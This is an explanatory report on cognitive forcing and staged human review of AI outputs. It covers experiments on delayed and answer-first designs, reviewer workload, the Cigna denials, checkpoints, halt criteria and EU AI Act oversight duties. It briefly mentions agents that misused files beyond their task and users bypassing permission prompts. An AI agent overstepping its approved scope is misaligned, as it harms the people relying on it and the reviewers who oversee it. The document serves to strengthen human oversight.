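A permission prompt makes a developer stop without making her think, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can see or accept an AI's recommendation. In experiments, it often leads people to accept fewer wrong answers, but it can also lead them to reject more right ones, so their decisions don't clearly improve overall. Researchers have tested delaying the AI's answer and requiring people to answer first. Locking the approval button and requiring written reasons are still mostly proposals.

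### Three ways to hold back a recommendation

Many AI tools show their suggestion at once, sometimes with an explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that explanations do little good because people seldom weigh each one and instead follow the AI according to their general view of how good it is. The researchers tested three designs meant to break that habit. In the first, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed "AI is processing the image". In the third, they answered on their own, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer.

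The 199 online workers looked at photos of meals and chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each, along with a low-carbohydrate replacement that was similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Each person tried two designs. The possible designs included having no AI and seeing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
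|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). But in the meals that the AI got wrong, people who had no AI still found the right ingredient almost twice as often. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

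Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because the gains and losses from forcing nearly cancelled out. When the AI was right, people seem to have found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points on three quarters of the meals, but raised it by 19 points on the quarter where the AI was wrong.

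Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much each mistake matters. If missing a fault is no worse than rejecting a sound output, then by these figures forcing is worthwhile only when more than about 21% of outputs are faulty. If missing a fault is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about 2.6%. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, and the calculation leaves out the reviewer's time. The 30-second wait was nearly as long as the average time people spent on a question, which was about 35 seconds including the questionnaires.

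The three forcing designs did about equally well. On average, fewer than 50 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between them.

People can get round all three designs by clicking the button at once, looking at something else for 30 seconds, or entering any answer and then copying the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits, who had mostly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. That makes sense in an experiment, but an organisation can't drop its careless reviewers from the results, and they are probably the ones most likely to get round the designs.

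### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues offer only limited support for their claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but those differences could be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably from one another on any rating.

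The main evidence for a trade-off is that people who gave lower ratings for trust and preference did better when the AI was wrong. The design may not have caused this correlation, since someone who distrusts an AI will probably both rate it lower and reject more of its suggestions.

The researchers also divided people by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 3% to 6% among the others. Only the first increase was statistically reliable, so the researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. But on the choice of ingredient alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for the others.

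People who enjoy effort were also the ones who objected to forcing. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing, while the other group's stayed at 3.93. If a company removed a forcing design because of complaints, those complaints might therefore have come mostly from people the design had helped.

### A delay before the output and a locked button after it

*To Trust or to Think* tested waiting as one of three designs and mostly combined their results. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) studied delay by itself in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* and found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes these experiments in more detail. People did simple visual recognition tasks, online and in person, with advice from an algorithm.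 When the advice came more slowly, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less.

This result is better than a general rise in caution, which would also have made people follow good algorithms less. In interviews, participants said they often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. Visual tasks suit this kind of wait well because the person can keep looking at the picture.

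These results don't show that locking the approval button for a few seconds would improve decisions. Before the output appears, a reviewer can only work on the case herself, which gives her an answer to compare with the AI's. Once she has seen the output, she starts from the AI's answer, and she may spend the locked seconds checking it or just waiting.

A developer also can't form her own view of a command until she knows what it is meant to do. An interface could first tell her that the agent is about to install a library and ask which folders the installation should change, then show the command beside her answer. This would reproduce the useful part of a slow algorithm, the chance to form a view before seeing the output, more closely than a locked button would.

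A lock also delays every case equally, whether it is easy or doubtful. Suppose a developer has half an hour to review 50 easy prompts and 10 doubtful ones. If she spends 6 seconds on each easy prompt, she has 150 seconds for each doubtful one. With a 20-second lock, the easy prompts take almost 17 minutes, which leaves 80 seconds for each doubtful one. She can avoid the lock by working in another window until it ends, or by writing a rule that lets such commands run without a prompt, as many users of Claude Code already do.

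Buçinca and colleagues suggest making reviewers wait or think first only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That requires predicting which cases those are, and the AI's confidence can be used for this only if it is well calibrated.

A delay before the output can also change what people think of the output. As described earlier, a pause made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful, but in experiments by Efendić and colleagues, people trusted algorithms' predictions less when the predictions came slowly. A pause meant for reflection could therefore raise or lower acceptance for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Telling people that the pause is meant to give them time to think might reduce this problem, whereas a message that the AI is "processing" encourages them to judge the output by the delay.

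### Answering first and sticking to it

In the alien-medicine puzzles, time pressure seemed to raise overreliance less when people answered before seeing the advice. Experts may respond differently, because they have more reason to trust their own first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's results and could revise it.

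The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked it with a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. Comparing findings just above and below this cutoff helps show how much the triangle influenced radiologists. Those who saw the AI's output at once reported 48% of the findings that scored 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those that scored 55% to 59%, a gap of 28 points. Those who answered before seeing it reported 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. Most of this smaller gap probably reflects real differences between the findings, because these radiologists rarely changed their answers after seeing the triangle. The triangle may account for roughly the remaining 13 points of the 28-point gap.

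Answering first created a different problem, because the eight radiologists seem to have anchored on their own answers instead of the AI's. After seeing the AI's results, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it.

That was often a mistake. Judged against the majority view of an expert panel, the AI was right about 94% of findings, and the radiologists who answered first were right about 90%. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Since a finding is either present or absent, one side was right in each disagreement, and these figures imply that it was the AI about two-thirds of the time.

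For findings on which experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Neither difference is large enough to mean much with so few people, but the pattern resembles the one in the meal experiment.

Seeing the AI's flags from the start made less difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged critical findings when they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% when they answered first. For other flagged findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings. If so, answering first may help least with those findings.

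Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output averaged 191 seconds per image, compared with 189 for those who saw it at once, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Yet those who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, while the others rated it 4.2. They also found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others, though that gap could be due to chance. Reopening a finished diagnosis may feel like extra work even when the whole job takes no longer.

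The first step was also easy to skip, because every answer on the form was preset to "no" and 0% likely. A hurried radiologist could submit the form unchanged and then copy the AI. These radiologists, who knew that researchers were studying them, mostly skipped the second step instead.

### Fewer accepted faults without better judgement

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested similar ideas with advice from a language model. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and guessed the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered first, then saw advice written with GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately made about half the advice wrong.

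On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 46% after. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, so answering first didn't make them good at knowing when to change their answer.

Bo and colleagues showed one group plain advice. The other groups saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, with highlights on words the model was less certain of, or rewritten to support an answer without stating it. To measure how well people told good advice from bad, they divided the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. If someone follows 80% of good advice and 60% of bad, the ratio is 1.33. If an intervention lowers these shares to 60% and 45%, she accepts less bad advice, but the ratio is still 1.33 because she has become more reluctant to follow the AI without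 getting better at knowing when she should.

Most of the results followed that pattern. On the logic questions, the highlights and the unstated answers led people to reject more bad advice, but neither reliably improved the ratio. Only the reminder did, and not for the beans. Since each person answered just four questions, the experiment doesn't show whether a reminder would still work after a month, and the researchers expect people to start ignoring it.

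People took significantly longer when the AI didn't state its answer. In the bean task, they had to finish a calculation to find out what the AI recommended, and some may have kept their own guess to avoid the work. More people would presumably do this under a deadline.

### Questions and written reasons before approval

A reviewer who has to explain an approval may notice that she hasn't checked what it depends on. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The administrator who deleted her logs might have written that the server didn't need to keep audit records, then realised that she didn't know. They also propose that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which would leave a record for later audits. For consequential steps, an agent could offer several options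 instead of one to accept or reject. Mitchell and colleagues argue for these measures in a position paper but don't test them, and they concede that users may dislike them.

In the closest test, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people received five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained one planted error. Before giving feedback, one group took a quiz on the assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

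People who took the assumptions quiz accepted fewer faulty outputs than people who did the what-if exercise (p = 0.008), but neither group differed reliably from people who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the quiz reduced overreliance most effectively. However, these results don't show whether the quiz helped or the what-if exercise did harm.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, links the quiz to less accurate feedback than no exercise. However, it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and it also reverses the comparison between faulty and sound plans. The researchers may have accidentally coded accurate feedback as inaccurate in this analysis, in which case it favours the quiz.

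People's opinions again didn't match what worked. They found doing both exercises more helpful than doing either alone, although doing both produced no reliable benefit. In separate interviews with 12 people, half preferred the assumptions quiz, while one called it "more annoying than helpful".

Which decisions need a written reason also matters. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could give one when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding, much as judges explain why they depart from sentencing guidelines. That makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it might reduce false halts but increase missed faults. Requiring reasons only for approvals would push reviewers toward halting. Requiring them for every decision would treat both choices equally but take the most time.

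A written reason also shows little unless someone reads it. A developer could type "looks fine" or paste in the agent's own explanation, and probably would after fifty prompts. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing may even have worsened automation bias, and links this to physicians' fatigue from too many alerts.

### Pauses in medical diagnosis

Doctors used structured pauses before designers borrowed them for AI. In a diagnostic time-out, a doctor stops before settling on a diagnosis and asks what else could explain the symptoms, sometimes using a checklist. The idea is that doctors who misdiagnose often have the knowledge they need but put the information together badly. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which measures taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

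The medical results may not carry over to people reviewing an AI's recommendations. A doctor who pauses over her own diagnosis has examined the patient and can return to the evidence, whereas a reviewer may have only the information the AI provided. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people that did include AI recommendations. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. The measures may have failed because thinking longer about such a case doesn't provide any new facts.

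A two-minute pause for each alert would take little nursing time in Kaiser Permanente's hospitals. All 21 hospitals together have about 44 alerts a day, so the pauses would total roughly an hour and a half. But if several alerts arrived together, the last patient in the queue would have to wait through all the pauses, and that patient may be the sickest.

### What the reviewer can do during a pause

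A pause can improve a decision only if the reviewer uses it to learn something that could change her mind. She might open a source she hasn't read or try the problem herself. A developer asked to approve `python3 setup.py` learns nothing about the script by staring at the command for half a minute, but ten seconds may be enough if she can open the script from the approval prompt.

Checking also has to be easy enough to be worth doing. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In the interviews about AI plans, people often went back to source material they had skipped when they did either exercise. The exercises may have been useful mainly because that material was readily available.

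In the earlier example with a 10% fault rate, waiting for a check reduced the loss by 6.1 units per output. If a compulsory pause leads half of reviewers to run that check and the rest just wait for the pause to end, the average benefit drops to about 3 units. Every reviewer is still delayed, so the pause is worthwhile only if the delay adds less loss than that. Making the check easier could therefore help more than lengthening the pause.

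The reviewer also needs the skill to use what she finds. A developer who can't read Python gains little from seeing the script, and thinking about it longer may only make her more confident in a bad guess. She would learn more from a trial run on a copy of her files, followed by a list of what the script changed.

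## How should an organisation set up staged review?

A reviewer can use a pause well only if she has enough time, access to the evidence and the skill to judge it. These depend largely on her employer, which also decides how many outputs she reviews, which steps need approval and who gives a second opinion. Arithmetic can guide some of these choices, but support for most of the others comes from expert advice or practice in other fields, not from experiments with people reviewing AI outputs.

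### Workload

If a reviewer can handle μ items an hour and λ items arrive each hour, the average time from an item's arrival to her decision is 60/(μ − λ) minutes. This standard formula assumes that items arrive at random, that she takes them in order, and that most reviews are short but a few are long. If she can handle 60 items an hour and 50 arrive, the average time is 6 minutes, including an average of one minute for the review. If 57 arrive, it is 20 minutes. A 14% increase in work more than triples the time to a decision because she has almost no spare time to clear a backlog after a busy spell.

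Working from a queue encourages reviewers to rush even when rushing does more harm than good. If a reviewer cuts each review to 40 seconds, she can handle 90 items an hour, and the average turnaround time falls from 20 minutes to 1.8. Her manager sees the shorter queue the same day, but a fault she misses may not be found for weeks. If 1% of items are faulty and her catch rate drops from 70% to 50%, she misses one more fault about every nine hours.

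An organisation can shorten the queue without shortening the reviews:

| Change, with 57 items an hour | Average time to decision |
|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes |
| Cut each review to 40 seconds | 1.8 minutes |
| Let automated rules decide a fifth of the items | 4.2 minutes |
| Add a second reviewer who shares the queue | 1.3 minutes |

The figure for automated rules is optimistic, since they would probably take the easiest items and leave the reviewer with slower ones.

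*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, advises setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. If reviews take one minute on average, a limit of 48 items an hour would keep the average time from request to decision at 5 minutes. The formula supports setting a limit, but the right number depends on how long careful reviews take and how much harm delays cause.

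### Reviews lasting 1.2 seconds

Review can become cursory when speed matters most. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours. Two minutes per case would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full time over the same two months.

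Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. In staged-review terms, the doctors were approving the software's output, a refusal to pay. Each month they received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistaken denials were likely to come back to the doctor who had signed them.

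Cigna (2023) replied that the process used simple code-matching software, not AI. The company said the process took place after treatment, so it denied nobody care, and that most patients paid nothing extra. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, from Becker's, Cigna said that a physician reviewed each claim the software didn't pay, receiving at most 50 at a time, and that these denials made up less than 1% of all its claims.

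The limit of 50 is compatible with one former doctor's account that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. The share of claims denied doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed them. The 1.2-second average suggests that the doctors could add very little to the software's check, though it doesn't show that the denials were wrong, and ProPublica gives no error rate.

The legal question of whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires remains open. *AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) describes a lawsuit over this question. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a federal court in 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people.

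Mitchell and colleagues propose removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when an output is approved. Neither change would have helped Cigna's doctors much unless they also had access to the patient's file and time to read it.

### Where to put checkpoints

A developer with half an hour for review can spend 30 seconds on each of 60 commands or seven and a half minutes on each of four checkpoints. The checkpoints are better only if they come while she can still prevent harm.

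The plan is a good first checkpoint, because stopping there wastes little work and people seem willing to reject plans. But reviewers can't spot a badly written command from the plan, so the organisation also needs a checkpoint immediately before any action it can't undo. By then the reviewer can see the actual command and list of files.

A change of scope calls for another checkpoint, since the earlier approval covered only what the reviewer knew at the time. Such changes include access to a new folder, a message to someone outside the company, or spending that the plan didn't mention. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority at every privileged action, especially after handoffs, delays, retries or changes of context. Software can do most of this checking and call a person only when the agent needs permission it doesn't already have.

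Between these points, the reviewer can look at reversible steps in batches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. Suppose a check takes c minutes, a step takes t minutes, and each step has a probability p of going wrong and spoiling the steps after it. Checking every n steps adds c/n minutes per step. Faults waste about p × t × n/2 minutes per step, because the average fault occurs halfway through the batch. The total is lowest when n = √(2c/(pt)).

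If a check takes two minutes, a step takes half a minute and one step in 200 goes wrong, the best interval between checks is 40 steps. Checking every 10 steps would roughly double the time lost. The formula assumes that a check finds every fault and takes the same time for any batch. In practice, larger batches take longer to read and make faults easier to miss, so the best interval is probably shorter.

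For an estimate that is updated regularly, such as the nurse's score, a checkpoint makes most sense when the score crosses a threshold or important new data arrive. Reviewing every hourly score would take time and add little evidence.

The argument for these positions is based on reasoning about reversibility and on reports of past incidents. For example, some of the agents that misused files had gone beyond their task, which a scope check might have caught. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that gave different groups different checkpoints and counted the faults each group caught.

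### Halt criteria and deadlines

Halt criteria are written conditions that will stop the job. The organisation should set them before the first output appears, for the same reason that medical researchers fix their stopping boundaries before a trial. Otherwise, a reviewer who likes the first output, or badly wants to finish, can decide that a warning sign doesn't matter.

A useful criterion describes something that a person or program can observe. "Halt if the agent tries to delete anything outside these two folders" needs little interpretation, whereas "halt if anything looks wrong" leaves the decision to a reviewer who may be in a hurry. The list of criteria should also be short. If ten independent criteria each wrongly stop 1% of sound outputs, together they stop almost 10%, and reviewers may get used to overriding them.

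Criteria will sometimes be wrong, so someone needs the power to change them. That person shouldn't be the one waiting for the result, and a change made during the job should leave a record of who made it and why.

Deadlines need similar rules. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions. A reviewer should be able to use these powers without asking anyone. Extending a deadline, however, delays other people's work, so the decision could go to a duty manager who neither requested the output nor has to approve it. To request an extension, the reviewer should say what evidence she is waiting for and when it will arrive.

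The organisation also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline. The default should be the choice that does less harm if it is wrong. For example, an agent waiting for approval to delete files should do nothing, while a hospital alert should go to the rapid response nurse.

The mathematics behind preset boundaries is strong for clinical trials. For AI review, it supports the general idea of setting criteria in advance, but it can't show which ones to choose.

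### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and work independently, both will miss 9% of faults (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer copies the first half the time, both will miss 19.5% (half of 30% plus half of 9%). The table also shows how many sound outputs are halted if each reviewer wrongly halts 5% of them and either reviewer can stop the job.

| Arrangement | Faults that get through | Sound outputs halted |
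|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% |
| Two, working independently | 9% | 9.8% |
| Two, with the second copying half the time | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| Two, with the second always copying | 30% | 5% |

Two reviewers who work separately can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard to see. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones, and half of all faults are hard. Each misses 30% of faults overall, and 13% are missed by both. If all faults were equally hard to see, both would miss only 9%.

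Anthropic's tester study shows something similar when the other reviewer is software. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software missed. They would probably have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. Settling disagreements this way can prevent the near-doubling of false alarms shown in the table when either reviewer can halt the work. Double reading is a useful model for AI review, but results from screening don't show how many faults a second reviewer would catch in an agent's work. That reviewer may see only a summary and a colleague's approval, whereas both radiologists can examine the whole image.

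A second reviewer who only signs off is clearly less useful than one who examines the evidence. In the Cigna case, one patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside doctor then reviewed the patient's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. This single case can't show that outside reviewers are generally better.

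A second reviewer is worth having only if enough outputs are faulty. With the earlier losses of 100 units for a missed fault and 10 for a false halt, an independent second reviewer prevents 2.1 units of loss per output when 10% are faulty, and adds 0.4 through extra false halts. When only 1% are faulty, she prevents 0.2 units and adds almost 0.5. The break-even fault rate is about 2.2%, and it is higher once her time is counted.

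If two reviewers split 57 items an hour, the average time to a decision stays at 1.3 minutes. If both review every item, the 20-minute delay returns. Double review therefore suits a few irreversible or high-risk actions. For these, the second reviewer should record a decision before seeing the first reviewer's.

### Planted faults and review times

The organisation can plant faults to find out whether its reviewers catch them. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. They also suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch given plenty of time. If reviewers catch 90% of the faults with plenty of time but only 60% normally, the workload is probably the cause. If they catch 60% either way, they may need better information or training.

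Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed planted fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence about one person. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50% requires about 90 planted faults before the fall and another 90 after it. Pooling results across the team reaches those numbers sooner and makes the test feel less like a trap.

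Planting faults to measure a reviewer's catch rate also changes her work. At 57 items an hour with a 1% fault rate, she meets a real fault about every two hours. If the organisation plants two an hour, most of the faults she sees are planted, and she may become more alert because faults are no longer rare. That could be a benefit, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. The two extra items also raise her load to 59 an hour, which increases the average time to a decision from 20 minutes to an hour, so she needs spare capacity before the planting starts.

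The test should include some sound outputs that look suspicious, so that reviewers can't score well by halting everything. Any planted fault must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it.

Review times are easier to collect, but they are a weaker measure of quality. A sudden drop in review times is a reason to look into the reviewer's workload. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, which comes closer to measuring whether she is checking. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target.

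Minimum-time rules are an example of that problem. A reviewer can wait out a 40-second minimum as easily as a locked approval button, which will make the log look better without improving her decisions. At Cigna, a minimum would have slowed the doctors without showing them a patient's file.

A minimum review time, like a locked button, takes time from difficult reviews and can overload a busy queue. Suppose half of a reviewer's items take 20 seconds and half take 100, so that she averages a minute and can handle 60 an hour. A 40-second minimum raises the average to 70 seconds and cuts her capacity to 51. If 57 items arrive each hour, the queue grows without limit unless she spends less time on the difficult ones. To get back to 60 an hour, she would have to cut those reviews from 100 seconds to 80.

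### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must supply a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output, among other things. Overseers must also be able to intervene, or to stop the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

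The requirement for two people is much narrower, applying to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

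Organisations that use high-risk systems must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A reviewer with 57 items an hour and no time to open a file arguably lacks that support, but neither this duty nor Article 14 sets a maximum workload, a minimum review time or a required catch rate. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a modest aim, since they can know about the bias and still approve a faulty output.

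These duties don't apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The National Law Review notes that the original date was 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A European hospital's risk score could fall into this second group. An agent that upgrades a software library probably falls into neither, so its users would have to adopt good review procedures voluntarily.

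### A complete procedure

An administrator needs to free space on a server whose disk will be full at 17:00, and an agent will find old log files to remove. This is the job from the opening example, where the danger was losing audit records. The times and numbers below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The administrator writes the halt criteria and lists the folders that the job should affect. | 10 minutes |
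| 13:10 | The agent submits its plan, and she compares it with her list. | 10 minutes |
| 13:20 | The agent searches the approved folders and lists 12,000 files to remove. It can read files but not change them. | None |
| 14:00 | She and a colleague check the list separately. Each searches for audit records and opens 60 random files. | 40 minutes |
| 14:20 | If both approve, the agent moves the files to a backup drive. | None |
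| 14:40 | She confirms that the server still works. | 5 minutes |
| A week later | She approves permanent deletion if nobody has needed the files. | 5 minutes |

The job halts if the list contains an audit record or a file outside the approved folders, if the files' total size exceeds the plan's estimate by more than 10%, or if the agent requests a new permission. Suppose the agent reports that a database is using most of the space and asks to shrink it. The plan didn't cover the database, so the agent must stop and submit a new plan.

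Writing the folder list first is a simple form of cognitive forcing, and it gives the administrator something to compare with the plan. If 1% of the files don't belong on the list, a random sample of 60 files has a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and two different samples have a 70% chance. But if only 12 of the 12,000 files are audit records, the two samples together have an 11% chance of including one. The search for audit records is therefore essential, and the reviewers need to know how the company labels them.

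The decision is due by 16:00. The duty manager may extend the deadline once, to 16:30, if the administrator is waiting for a specific answer, such as whether the legal department needs a folder. If there is still no decision, the agent moves nothing and the manager attaches spare storage. Having that storage ready removes much of the pressure to approve.

In about one job in ten, another colleague tests the reviewers by adding a copy of an audit record to the list under an ordinary log file's name. The agent has no permission to move this copy, so nothing happens if both reviewers miss it. Ten such tests would give only a rough catch rate, so the company should combine them with results from similar jobs.

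The procedure takes 70 minutes of staff time, while approving 40 separate commands at 15 seconds each would take 10 minutes. If losing the audit records would create 200 hours of work, the extra hour is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that loss by more than half a percentage point. For temporary files that the company could recreate in ten minutes, the administrator could skip the second reviewer, the samples and the week's wait, and let the agent delete them.
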